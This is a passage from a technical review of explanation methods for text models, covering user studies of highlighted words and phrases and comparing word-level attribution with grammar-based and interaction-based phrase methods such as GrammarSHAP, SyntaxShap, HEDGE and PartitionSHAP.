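The best result for professionals comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with labelled phrases. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, one label would mark "immigrants" as the target and another would mark the rest as a dehumanising comparison.

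The labelled phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, with no significant change in accuracy, while the policy rule saved no time. Accuracy did not fall significantly even on hateful posts with wrong explanations. But the phrases and labels came from human annotators, and Calabrese and colleagues deliberately made only 10% of the explanations for hateful posts wrong. The best model at the time produced much less accurate explanations, so the result shows what good highlights could achieve rather than what moderators would get from existing software.

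In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 professional translators machine translations to correct. Some saw highlights on words likely to be wrong, and others saw plain text. The highlights did not make them consistently faster. Most translators who had highlights were slower with them on medical texts, perhaps because a suspect medical term takes time to look up, but faster on social media posts.

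The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and missing negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors. This is a sign of better error detection, although only six translators used each type of display. Most translators did not believe the highlights had helped them find errors, and some found them distracting. Sarti and colleagues got similar opinions even about highlights based on other professionals' corrections. Unlike a heat map, which shows which inputs produced an output, these highlights showed where the output might be wrong.

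*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas et al., 2024) tested hand-made highlights and written explanations with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Written explanations made the crowdworkers more accurate. They had no detectable effect on the journalists, but with so few journalists the study could have missed a moderate effect. Explanations also increased trust, and some crowdworkers followed the AI blindly when it was wrong.

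Expertise can both help and hurt when people check an AI's labels. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, when the tutors saw highlights, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong labels than the Prolific group did (65% against 79%), but they rejected twice as many of its correct ones (20% against 10%). Since the AI was usually right, the tutors were less accurate overall.

Studies with clinicians have mostly collected opinions. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 14 clinicians said LIME's highlights in hospital admission notes matched their own thinking, while 21 complained that highlights based on the model's attention were often irrelevant. *CHiRPE* (2026) asked clinicians to rate several formats, including word-level SHAP plots and coloured transcripts. Neither study shows whether the highlights improved medical decisions. Unfavourable opinions don't settle whether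 highlights help either. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) disliked word highlights for spotting fake reviews, though a few thought they saved time.

Two studies measured what clinicians did, but neither tested word-level attribution. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered more questions correctly with a model's help but also followed some of its mistakes. Every physician saw source documents with relevant sentences highlighted, so the study could not measure what the highlighting contributed. The researchers sensibly withheld the system's recommended answer from the language model that chose the sentences, so it could not select evidence in that answer's favour.

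*CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences that a summary of a medical record may have left out. In a preliminary test, three clinicians caught more omissions with the flags than without them. All three were co-authors of the paper, so the result needs repeating with clinicians who were not involved in the work.

### What sets the successful highlights apart?

Highlights were more useful when people had to find something, such as a breach of policy or a mistranslated word, than when they had to form an opinion of a short text. Task length may also matter. Highlights saved time on comments, posts and answers that took 12 to 62 seconds to judge, but slowed people down on tutor responses that took about six seconds. A short response leaves little reading to skip, and people also have to consider the highlights.

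The successful highlights also had a clear meaning. A moderator can see from a label such as "target" how a phrase relates to the policy, and a translator can see from an error flag where to check. With an attribution score, readers must work out for themselves why the word mattered and what to do about it. Arora and colleagues' participants could do this while they could see the highlights and test their ideas on the model, much as a developer would. Under those conditions, integrated gradients helped them change the model's output, but they did not learn enough to do it unaided.

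People, error detectors or language models chose most of the highlights that saved time or improved error detection, so it is hard to credit attribution methods with these benefits. Attribution scores, hand-picked phrases and the words that a model had actually used each failed to improve decisions in at least one experiment.

Almost none of these studies compared words with longer units. Carton and colleagues came closest, comparing their usual highlights, which could cover whole phrases, with a version that marked only single toxic words such as "morons". People were right 51.8% of the time with the single words and 52.4% with the usual highlights, and they worked at almost the same speed. The longer highlights gave no detectable advantage, even though the comparison was somewhat unfair to the single words, which came from a simpler model and did not always match the prediction on screen.

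## Can grammar supply better units than words?

Several explanation methods use a parser to divide a sentence into grammatical phrases. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand a model better with these phrases than with single words, and tests without readers give mixed results. The longer highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment covered whatever words their model selected, rather than phrases identified by a parser.

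### Two kinds of tree

Take the sentence "The gnocchi was not good". A *constituency tree* divides it into phrases, and divides those into smaller phrases or words (single-word phrases are left out here):

```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   ├── The
│   └── gnocchi
└── verb phrase
    ├── was
    ├── not
    └── good
```

In this common style of tree, "the gnocchi" and "was not good" are constituents, but "not good" isn't, because "was", "not" and "good" each attach directly to the verb phrase. So even a perfect parser may not return the group that someone studying negation would want.

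A *dependency tree* has no phrases. Every word except the top one hangs from another word, called its head:

```
was
├── gnocchi
│   └── The
├── not
└── good
```

Here, "was" is at level 1, "gnocchi", "not" and "good" are at level 2, and "The" is at level 3. The levels depend partly on convention, since some parsers put "good" at the top and attach "was" to it.

### GrammarSHAP: one score per phrase

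Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022), in *GrammarSHAP*, combine a constituency parser with KernelSHAP. Their method has five steps:

1. The parser builds a constituency tree for each sentence.
2. The program chooses a depth in the tree. At the lowest depth, every word is its own group. One step up, the example would have the groups "The gnocchi", "was", "not" and "good". The next step would leave "The gnocchi" and "was not good", and the last would leave the whole sentence.
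3. The program creates versions of the text with some groups missing. It always removes a whole group, by replacing its tokens with a placeholder called a mask token.
4. It runs the model on these versions and solves for one score per group, as KernelSHAP does for single tokens.
5. It repeats the calculation at other depths.

The result is a series of heat maps, from single words up to whole sentences.

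KernelSHAP normally replaces removed tokens with tokens from a set of background texts. This gave the end-of-input token a high score, because substituting it for other tokens changed the length of the text. Using mask tokens instead solved that problem and made the method about 60 times faster.

Mosca and colleagues timed three methods on a laptop, using 20 film reviews and a small transformer that classifies sentiment:

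| Method | Average time per explanation |
| --- | --- |
| PartitionSHAP, which merges tokens in pairs | 2 seconds |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, with word scores added up for each phrase | 3,554 seconds |

GrammarSHAP's advantage over the summed scores probably comes more from the mask tokens than from grammar. If mask tokens also made the summed method 60 times faster, it would take about a minute.

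The researchers judged the explanations only by inspecting examples. In reviews that mixed praise and complaints, GrammarSHAP highlighted both, while the summed scores highlighted only the parts that agreed with the overall label. This makes GrammarSHAP's heat maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge this gap and name quantitative evaluation as their first priority for future work.

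### Why a phrase's score is not the sum of its words' scores

Suppose a model outputs 1 if "not", "very" and "good" are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the words are added one at a time, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each word comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values for "very" and "good" add up to 2/3.

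Treating "very good" as one unit leaves two players, "not" and "very good", and each comes last in half of the orders. The phrase now scores 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the score for "not" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the word nor the model has changed. Someone who moves between the depths of a GrammarSHAP explanation could see the same kind of shift and mistake it for a fact about the model.

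Both figures are valid. The sum divides the credit among three separate words, while the group score treats "very good" as either wholly present or wholly absent. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two figures agree if the output is a sum of separate parts, each depending on only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. Sentences rarely meet either condition, since "not" changes the effect of other words and "the" makes a noun likely to follow.

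Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it is slower to compute and isn't a true Shapley value for the group. For readers, though, the sum has the advantage that scores at different depths always agree.

The *Banzhaf value*, a relative of the Shapley value, avoids the conflict for pairs. It averages a word's contribution over all subsets of the other words, giving each subset equal weight. In the example, "good" makes a difference to only one of the four subsets of "not" and "very", so it scores 1/4. "Very" also scores 1/4, and the pair scores 1/2 whether one adds their scores or merges the words into one unit. However, the three word scores add up to only 3/4, although the output is 1.

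### LS-Tree: grammar behind the word scores

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, based an earlier method on the Banzhaf value. Their program runs the model once for each node of the constituency tree, with only the words under that node present. It then looks for the word scores whose sums come closest to the results:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S} \Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i\Bigr]^2$$

Here *S* is the set of words under one node, *v(S)* is how far those words alone move the output from its value for a blank text, and *ψ<sub>i</sub>* is the score of word *i*. The number of runs grows only linearly with sentence length.

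LS-Tree also gives each phrase an interaction score. It fits the word scores with and without the phrase's node and measures how much they change. Both fits leave out all larger phrases that contain the phrase. If the model only adds up the contributions of individual words, the interaction is zero. In "Funny but perilously slight", a BERT classifier had its strongest interaction at the node joining "funny" and "but perilously slight".

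The method can also show whether a model distinguishes two meanings of a word. For the phrase containing "while", BERT's interaction was 2.17 times the average in a review that used the word to mean "whereas", but less than a tenth of the average in two reviews where it referred to time. These are only three examples, but they show that phrase scores can be used in a way that single-word scores cannot.

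### SyntaxShap: grammar limits the combinations

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to explain a language model's next-word predictions. Ordinary Shapley values use every *coalition*, meaning every possible subset of the words. SyntaxShap uses only those that contain every word above a given level of the tree, any selection of words from that level, and no words below it.

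"The gnocchi was not good" has 32 possible coalitions, and SyntaxShap allows 10 of them. "Was not" is allowed, but "not good" isn't, because it lacks "was". To score "good", the program adds it to each of the five allowed coalitions that contain neither "good" nor anything below its level:

- the empty text
- "was"
- "gnocchi was"
- "was not"
- "gnocchi was not"

The score is the unweighted average of the five changes in the predicted word's probability. Scoring the whole sentence takes 25 such comparisons, while exact Shapley values take 80. A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more. In this sentence, it would favour "was".

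*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) incorrectly describes SyntaxShap as treating related tokens as coherent units. The rule works by level, not by phrase, so "gnocchi" can be present without "The". The program may also add "The" to "was", producing the ungrammatical "The was".

SyntaxShap does not satisfy the *efficiency* axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. It satisfies the symmetry axiom, which gives equal scores to words with equal effects, only for words at the same level. Efficiency fails because of how SyntaxShap restricts coalitions and averages over them. Amara and colleagues attribute the failure to the non-linearity of language models, but ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency for any model, linear or not.

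The two sentiment models with identical heat maps for "not good" show what the restriction can achieve. In model A, "not" reverses a favourable "good", while in model B only "not" matters. In the dependency tree for this phrase, "not" is a dependent of "good".

| Method | A, "not" | A, "good" | B, "not" | B, "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| LS-Tree | −0.67 | +0.33 | −1 | 0 |
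| SyntaxShap | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Both grammar-based methods show that "good" matters in model A, but the scores for model A no longer add up to its output of −1. GrammarSHAP doesn't distinguish model A from model B, because its scores are ordinary Shapley values at every depth. LS-Tree's interaction score does distinguish them, since it is −1.33 for model A and 0 for model B.

SyntaxShap still gives one score per word, however, so its heat map doesn't show any grammar, and "New" and "York" can still have different colours. GrammarSHAP changes the display as well as the calculation. If the problem is that readers merge the colours within a phrase, only changing the display can address it.

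### How faithful is SyntaxShap?

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on two language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Mistral 7B. They used a form of the sufficiency test, keeping only the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost, so lower figures are better. The table covers two datasets, Generics (general statements) and ROCStories (sentences from short stories).

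| Method | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Deletion of single words | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

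SyntaxShap had a modest lead over the other methods on Mistral, but on GPT-2 it did worse than simple deletion, which ignores grammar. The lead on Mistral is harder to interpret because deletion and sampled Shapley values, both standard methods, strangely did worse than random scores there.

The researchers also examined 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, as when it continued "A father is not a" with "father". They expected the negation word to get a low score, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80% of cases. They conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations. The result could also mean that SyntaxShap gives negation words too much weight, and the experiment can't show which interpretation is right.

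The same team later dropped the dependency tree. Their new method, ConceptX, presented in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025), still uses a grammar tool to select content words, such as nouns and verbs, but doesn't combine them into phrases. It scores only these words, by how much each affects the meaning of the whole response. The team left SyntaxShap out of their comparison because SyntaxShap suits only single-token outputs.

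### When the parser is wrong

Grammatical units require a parser, which adds a source of error that word-level heat maps don't have. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* that the best parsers score at least 95% on news text by F1, a measure that accounts for both wrong and missing phrases. The type of parser GrammarSHAP uses scored 86.9% on forum posts, 86.1% on dialogue and 84.3% on reviews, where roughly one phrase in six would be wrong or missing. GPT-4 scored 75.6% on reviews even when the researchers counted only its valid trees, though newer language models may do better.

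One such mistake seems to appear in Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues' *SelfExplain* (2021), which describes a classifier that explains its predictions with phrases from a constituency tree. For a film review containing "kind of heart warming", the classifier returned "of heart" as one of the most important phrases. The separate words "heart" and "warming" would have been more useful to a reader.

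SyntaxShap recommends its method only for simple English sentences, because the parser it uses is less accurate in other languages. Its tests also excluded sentences with punctuation or more than 15 tokens, which would rule out many real reviews, such as "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi."

Parsers can do worse on specialised text. *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing* (2022) found that accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on tweets than on the kind of text the parser had learned from, and nearly 26 points lower on clinical text. The paper describes the clinical result as probably too poor for practical use. A parser trained on other kinds of text may therefore miss phrases such as "shortness of breath" in medical notes.

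A single Finnish word can also express what takes several words in English. "Talossanikin" means "in my house too", and a tree whose smallest unit is the word doesn't allow separate scores for "house" and "too". SyntaxShap can score the pieces of a word separately, but the tokenizer determines those pieces, which may not match the meaningful parts.

In languages with freer word order, a constituent may be split by other words. *Discontinuous Constituent Parsing with Pointer Networks* (2020) gives a German example in which the verb "kam" ("came") interrupts the noun phrase "Es … nichts Interessantes" ("nothing interesting"). *Discontinuous Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (2020) notes that such splits also occur in languages with rigid word order. GrammarSHAP's calculation could handle a split constituent, because it doesn't require the words to be adjacent, but its parser produces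 only continuous constituents. The display would also have to show that two separate patches of colour share one score.

Program code avoids many of these problems, because a programming language has an exact grammar. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* describes ASTrust, a method that attaches a model's confidence to grammatical structures in code instead of to single tokens. A correct parse still doesn't guarantee that the model relied on those structures.

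### Do models group words as grammar does?

Even a perfect parse describes only the sentence, so its phrases may not match the units the model used. For example, if a classifier relied on "not good" but the parse grouped "was not good", the phrase's score would include "was", which the classifier may have ignored.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, concludes that language models encode a nontrivial amount of grammar, though less for languages with fewer digital resources. But finding grammatical information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it for a given output. Only 19% of the studies intervened in a model to test cause and effect, and the review found little insight into the detailed mechanisms.

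People and language models sometimes treat grammatical constituents as units. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, asked both to infer from a single example which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete a whole constituent rather than an arbitrary string of words. This supports using grammatical units for tasks that involve rearranging or shortening sentences, but sentiment classification is a different kind of task.

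Grammar appears to play a smaller role when interactions between words are measured. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found that how strongly two words interacted depended mainly on the distance between them in the text. Among pairs at the same distance, words that were closer in the dependency tree interacted more, but this pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, which generates text from left to right. Words in idioms such as "break a leg" also tended to interact more than average, and idioms are units of meaning that a parser does not necessarily single out.

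Trees taken from the models themselves also suggest that models don't always group words by grammar. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) found that BERT's trees differed substantially from linguists' trees, yet worked as well as a parser's trees, or slightly better, for classifying opinions about particular aspects of a product or restaurant. *Does syntax matter?* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that after RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was trained on the same kind of task, its trees beat a parser's and centred more on sentiment words. Training for a task can evidently shift a model's groupings away from grammar, so grammatical units may be least faithful for specialised classifiers, the kind of model GrammarSHAP's developers set out to explain.

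### Has anyone tested grammatical units with readers?

No published experiment seems to have compared grammatical phrases with single words while keeping the model, the scoring method and the display the same. The papers on LS-Tree, GrammarSHAP and SyntaxShap report no tests with readers.

The closest test of this question is an evaluation of SelfExplain. Fourteen computer science graduate students compared explanations for 50 film-review excerpts. Rajagopal and colleagues report that the students found SelfExplain's explanations more understandable and better at justifying the label than those of two older methods. However, SelfExplain also showed influential phrases from the training data and scored its phrases differently, so it is impossible to tell whether the students preferred it because of its grammatical units. In a smaller test, three people predicted the classifier's output for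 16 excerpts, and they performed an average of 22% better with SelfExplain's explanations than with no explanation. This test did not compare the explanations with word highlights.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, asked people to rank explanations of a sentiment classifier by how much each one made them trust the classifier. The top-ranked method scored each phrase directly, by masking it in many different contexts. It ranked significantly above a version of SHAP (*p* < 0.001), but both sets of scores appeared as colours on the same parse tree. The experiment is therefore evidence that how phrases are scored affects trust, but it doesn't show that phrases are better units than words.

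## Can the phrases that matter be found from the model itself?

A model's own outputs can show which words belong together. If two words interact strongly, an explanation can treat them as a unit even if a parser would separate them. Methods that do this find combinations that single-word scores miss, and they do better in some automatic tests of faithfulness. There is very little evidence on whether people can understand the results.

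### From word scores to phrase scores

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, worked with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that updates an internal state as it reads each word. In their example, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative although "favorite" is positive. Four existing methods, including integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. The researchers' method, *contextual decomposition*, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

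The method splits the network's internal state into two parts. One part, *β*, comes only from the chosen phrase, and the other, *γ*, involves the rest of the text. An LSTM updates its state partly by multiplying signals, so each product expands into four terms:

$$(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2) = \beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\gamma_2 + \gamma_1\beta_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2$$

Only the first term counts towards the phrase. The two mixed terms are interactions with other words, so they go to *γ*. After the last word, *β* gives the phrase's score. The network also passes sums through curved functions, which the method has to approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) warns that the approximation can divide credit wrongly between a phrase and its interactions.

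Contextual decomposition can score any phrase but provides no way to choose which ones to score, and a 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken strings of words. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) adds a search method called *agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD). ACD builds a tree of phrases by starting with single words and extending them one neighbour at a time, ranking each possible extension by how much it changes the score. For "not very good", the tree would show "very" strengthening "good", and then "not" reversing "very good".

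Such a tree can locate an error. An LSTM wrongly labelled one film review positive. ACD showed that the model scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a long complaint later in the sentence as negative, and that the error appeared only when the two phrases were combined. A heat map of words could not have shown where the error arose.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. On ImageNet photographs, they beat chance only with ACD. On handwritten digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods. The results are only suggestive because the test had so few participants and used images rather than text.

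A phrase's score can also depend heavily on the words around it. The masking method of Jin and colleagues reduces this dependence by averaging the score over alternative contexts drawn from a language model.

### HEDGE: cut where the interaction is weakest

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and keeps cutting it in two at the point where the parts interact least. It needs only the classifier's outputs. The interaction between two neighbouring parts *a* and *b* is

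$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a,b\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{a,b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* contains *a*, *b* and a few neighbouring pieces of text (two in the experiments), *M* is the number of pieces in *N*, and *f(S)* is the probability of the model's chosen label when only the pieces in *S* are present. The square brackets contain the interaction in one context, and the fraction averages it over contexts.

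Take the text "gnocchi not good" and a classifier that labels it negative. These illustrative figures are its probabilities for "negative":

| Other words present | Without "gnocchi" | With "gnocchi" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| not | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| good | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| not good | 0.90 | 0.96 |

1. There are two places to cut. Between "gnocchi" and "not good", the interaction is 0.96 − 0.55 − 0.90 + 0.50 = 0.01. Between "gnocchi not" and "good", it is 0.96 − 0.65 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.71. HEDGE makes the first cut.
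2. Only "not good" is left to divide. The interaction between its words is 0.70 without "gnocchi" and 0.71 with it, an average of 0.705. In a longer text, HEDGE would compare all the remaining cuts and make the weakest one next, so "not good" would stay together until late.
3. HEDGE scores each piece by showing it to the model alone and subtracting the probability of the other label from that of the chosen one.

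```
gnocchi not good (+0.92)
├── gnocchi (+0.10)
└── not good (+0.80)
    ├── not (+0.20)
    └── good (−0.80)
```

Scores above zero support the label "negative". The tree shows that "good" alone scores below zero and that adding "not" reverses the sign. The scores of the parts don't add up to the score of the phrase, so a reader can tell that the words interact.

A weakness of the published rule is that it picks the lowest interaction rather than the one closest to zero. Suppose "not good" occurs in a review that the model judges positive overall. Then *f* is the probability of "positive", so the interaction between the two words changes from +0.70 to −0.70. Taken literally, the rule would separate "not" from "good" before separating two words that don't interact.

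The phrases that HEDGE finds don't have to be grammatical units. In "a waste of good performance", the highest-scoring phrase was "waste of good", which no parser would treat as a constituent. Merging upwards from single words with the same interaction measure did worse on this example, joining "waste" with "good" only at the top of the hierarchy. HEDGE can also show differences between models. On one positive review, BERT relied on "not a bad" and classified the review correctly, while an LSTM missed the link between "not" and "bad" and misclassified it.

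In the human evaluation, nine people from Mechanical Turk saw film reviews, each with the highest-scoring word or phrase from one method. They guessed the model's label or answered that they couldn't tell. The researchers limited phrases to five words because some of the top phrases were too long to be user-friendly. There were 100 reviews, and the table shows how often the guesses matched the LSTM:

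| Method | Guesses that matched the model |
| --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 89% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Deletion of single words | 82% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 78% |
| ACD | 68% |
| KernelSHAP | 56% |

HEDGE's lead over LIME is too small to mean much with 100 reviews. The LSTM was right 87% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanation and named the review's true sentiment would have matched the model's prediction almost as often as people did with HEDGE. BERT was right 97% of the time, but people using HEDGE matched only 75% of its predictions. They saw only the top phrase, so the test didn't measure whether the tree is readable.

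### PartitionSHAP: a fixed tree with additive scores

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, also works through a tree, but for text it builds the tree by default using rules of thumb for merging neighbouring tokens, such as joining the pieces of a word early and joining across punctuation late. It uses the model's outputs only to compute the scores.

The method first divides the total change in output between the two main branches of the tree, then divides each branch's share between its own two branches, and so on down to the tokens. While it divides one branch's share, it keeps or removes each of the other branches as a whole. Game theorists call the resulting scores *Owen values*. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows roughly with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with each added token.

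With the tree and probabilities from the gnocchi example, PartitionSHAP gives "gnocchi" +0.055 and "not good" +0.405, which add up to the total change of 0.46. It then splits the phrase's score into +0.453 for "not" and −0.048 for "good" (rounded). A phrase's score therefore always equals the sum of its words' scores, which is not true of GrammarSHAP, but a word's score can change with the tree. "Good" is also nearly uncoloured here, although HEDGE gives it −0.80. This is because PartitionSHAP averages the word's effect with and without "not", while HEDGE shows what the model does with "good" alone.

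### Groups of separated words

ACD, HEDGE and PartitionSHAP for text group only neighbouring words. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that this restriction suits human reading habits but not transformers, which relate all the words in a text at once. Their method merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are in the text. It measures interaction by how much each group's score changes when the other is missing and ignores the sign of the change, which also avoids the weakness in HEDGE's rule.

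The researchers deleted or blanked out the highest-scoring 10% and 20% of words and recorded how far the probability of BERT's predicted label fell. The average fall across film reviews and sentence pairs was 62.8 percentage points with their method, 56.2 with LIME and 54.7 with HEDGE. A version that could merge only neighbouring words beat ordinary word scores but was consistently worse than the unrestricted version, which supports their claim that the words a model groups together need not be adjacent. Not all of the benefit comes from choosing the right groups, since even random merging sometimes did slightly better than scoring single words on the short film reviews.

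Searching through so many pairs is slow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, proposed a faster method, the Poincaré Explanation. It has three steps:

1. Two trained projections place the words in a curved space in which room grows rapidly towards the edge, much as branches multiply in a tree. (The Poincaré ball is a standard model of this space.) One projection arranges words by their relation to the labels, and the other by their position in a dependency tree.
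2. The program deletes each word and records the change in the model's output.
3. It combines the distances and the deletion effects into one measure and joins the closest words and groups first.

On Yelp reviews, this took 2.2 seconds per text, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for two versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. But one projection is trained on grammatical trees, so the groups no longer come from the model alone.

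The Poincaré method also had a large lead in faithfulness on film reviews. Deleting its top words lowered the probability of the label by an average of 0.328, compared with 0.135 for the best rival. The rivals' figures look suspiciously low. HEDGE scored 0.134 here when 20% of the words were deleted, but its developers had reported 0.479 for BERT on sentences from the same collection of reviews. Differences in how the classifiers were trained may explain some of the gap. The test also used only the scores of individual words, so it didn't check whether the groups were right. HEDGE's figures have the same limitation.

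Some of the separated groups make sense to a reader. In "lacking the slightest bit of wit", the Poincaré method joined "slightest" with "wit" and then added "lacking". Others are harder to interpret. In "lovingly dished out humor", it joined "out" with "humor" and then added "delightful" from earlier in the sentence.

### Links between a claim and its evidence

Separated words matter most when a task involves two texts. A fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, so its answer may depend on a phrase in the claim that contradicts a phrase in the evidence. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) explain such answers with *span interactions*. Each interaction links a *span* (an unbroken string of words) in the first text to a span in the second, and each link has a single score.

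Take the claim words "gnocchi" and "bland" and the evidence words "pasta", "quite" and "tasteless". An attribution method first scores every pair of tokens across the two texts. These scores are illustrative:

| | pasta | quite | tasteless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **gnocchi** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **bland** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The *Louvain algorithm*, designed to find communities in large networks, treats the tokens as people and the scores as the strength of their ties. Each token starts in its own community. The algorithm moves tokens between communities as long as this increases a quantity called modularity, then merges each community into a single point and repeats the process. In its simplest form, modularity is

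$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

where *W* is the total of all the scores, *W<sub>c</sub>* is the total inside community *c*, and *D<sub>c</sub>* adds up the ties of all the tokens in *c*. The second term is the share of ties one would expect inside the community by chance. Putting "gnocchi" with "pasta", and "bland" with "quite" and "tasteless", gives *Q* = 0.32. Moving "quite" to the first community would lower it to 0.25, and a single community containing everything would score 0.

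The program then joins neighbouring tokens within each community, which links "gnocchi" with "pasta" and "bland" with "quite tasteless". Ray Choudhury and colleagues add up the token scores in each link, so the "bland" link ranks first, with 1.1 against 0.6. Adding favours longer spans, whereas averaging would put the "gnocchi" link ahead by 0.60 to 0.55.

The researchers also asked people to mark links in 7,071 pairs of texts. In "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", for example, "two women" and "two men" are opposites. Removing the shortest meaningful spans that people linked had a larger effect on the models than removing random phrases. In the fact-checking data, removing longer linked spans mostly had a smaller effect, relative to their length, than removing random phrases, probably because the long spans contained many words the models did not need.

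Links built by the Louvain algorithm were often sufficient to preserve the model's answer. But removing them lowered the probability of the answer less than removing random phrases did, so they missed much of what the model relied on. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the spans can start or end in the middle of a phrase, and that a link doesn't show whether its two spans agree or conflict.

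### Tokens, token pairs or span pairs?

The most direct comparison of words with longer units is *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, by Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein. They compared scores for single tokens, for pairs of tokens across two texts and for pairs of spans. They built each kind of explanation with three techniques, based on Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. They used two transformer models, BERT and BART, and two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. This makes 12 combinations of technique, model and dataset.

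Sun and colleagues allowed each kind of explanation the same number of distinct tokens, because a pair of spans usually covers more text than a token and would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

On comprehensiveness, single tokens were best in seven of the 12 combinations and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs were never best, probably because they include words that add context but don't affect the output. On sufficiency, span pairs were best in seven combinations and single tokens in three. But on FEVER, span pairs did little or no better than randomly chosen spans, while single tokens always did better than random tokens.

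The table shows two other measures. Agreement is how well the selected tokens matched those that people marked, as average precision in percent. Simulation gain is how many F1 points the explanation added when another model predicted the original model's outputs. Each cell gives the figures for single tokens, token pairs and span pairs, in that order.

| Model and dataset | Technique | Agreement | Simulation gain |
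| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SNLI | Shapley | 75.5 / 74.9 / 75.6 | 2.7 / 1.9 / 3.2 |
| | Attention | 77.6 / 79.6 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 0.6 / 2.0 |
| | Integrated gradients | 70.7 / 73.2 / 76.5 | 1.3 / 1.1 / 4.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | Shapley | 58.1 / 66.9 / 67.0 | 3.9 / 2.6 / 3.8 |
| | Attention | 56.9 / 67.3 / 68.7 | 2.2 / 3.9 / 5.2 |
| | Integrated gradients | 61.1 / 70.5 / 72.2 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 5.1 |
| BART, SNLI | Shapley | 65.7 / 84.9 / 80.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 / 7.9 |
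| | Attention | 73.7 / 75.9 / 76.3 | 1.5 / 4.3 / 7.4 |
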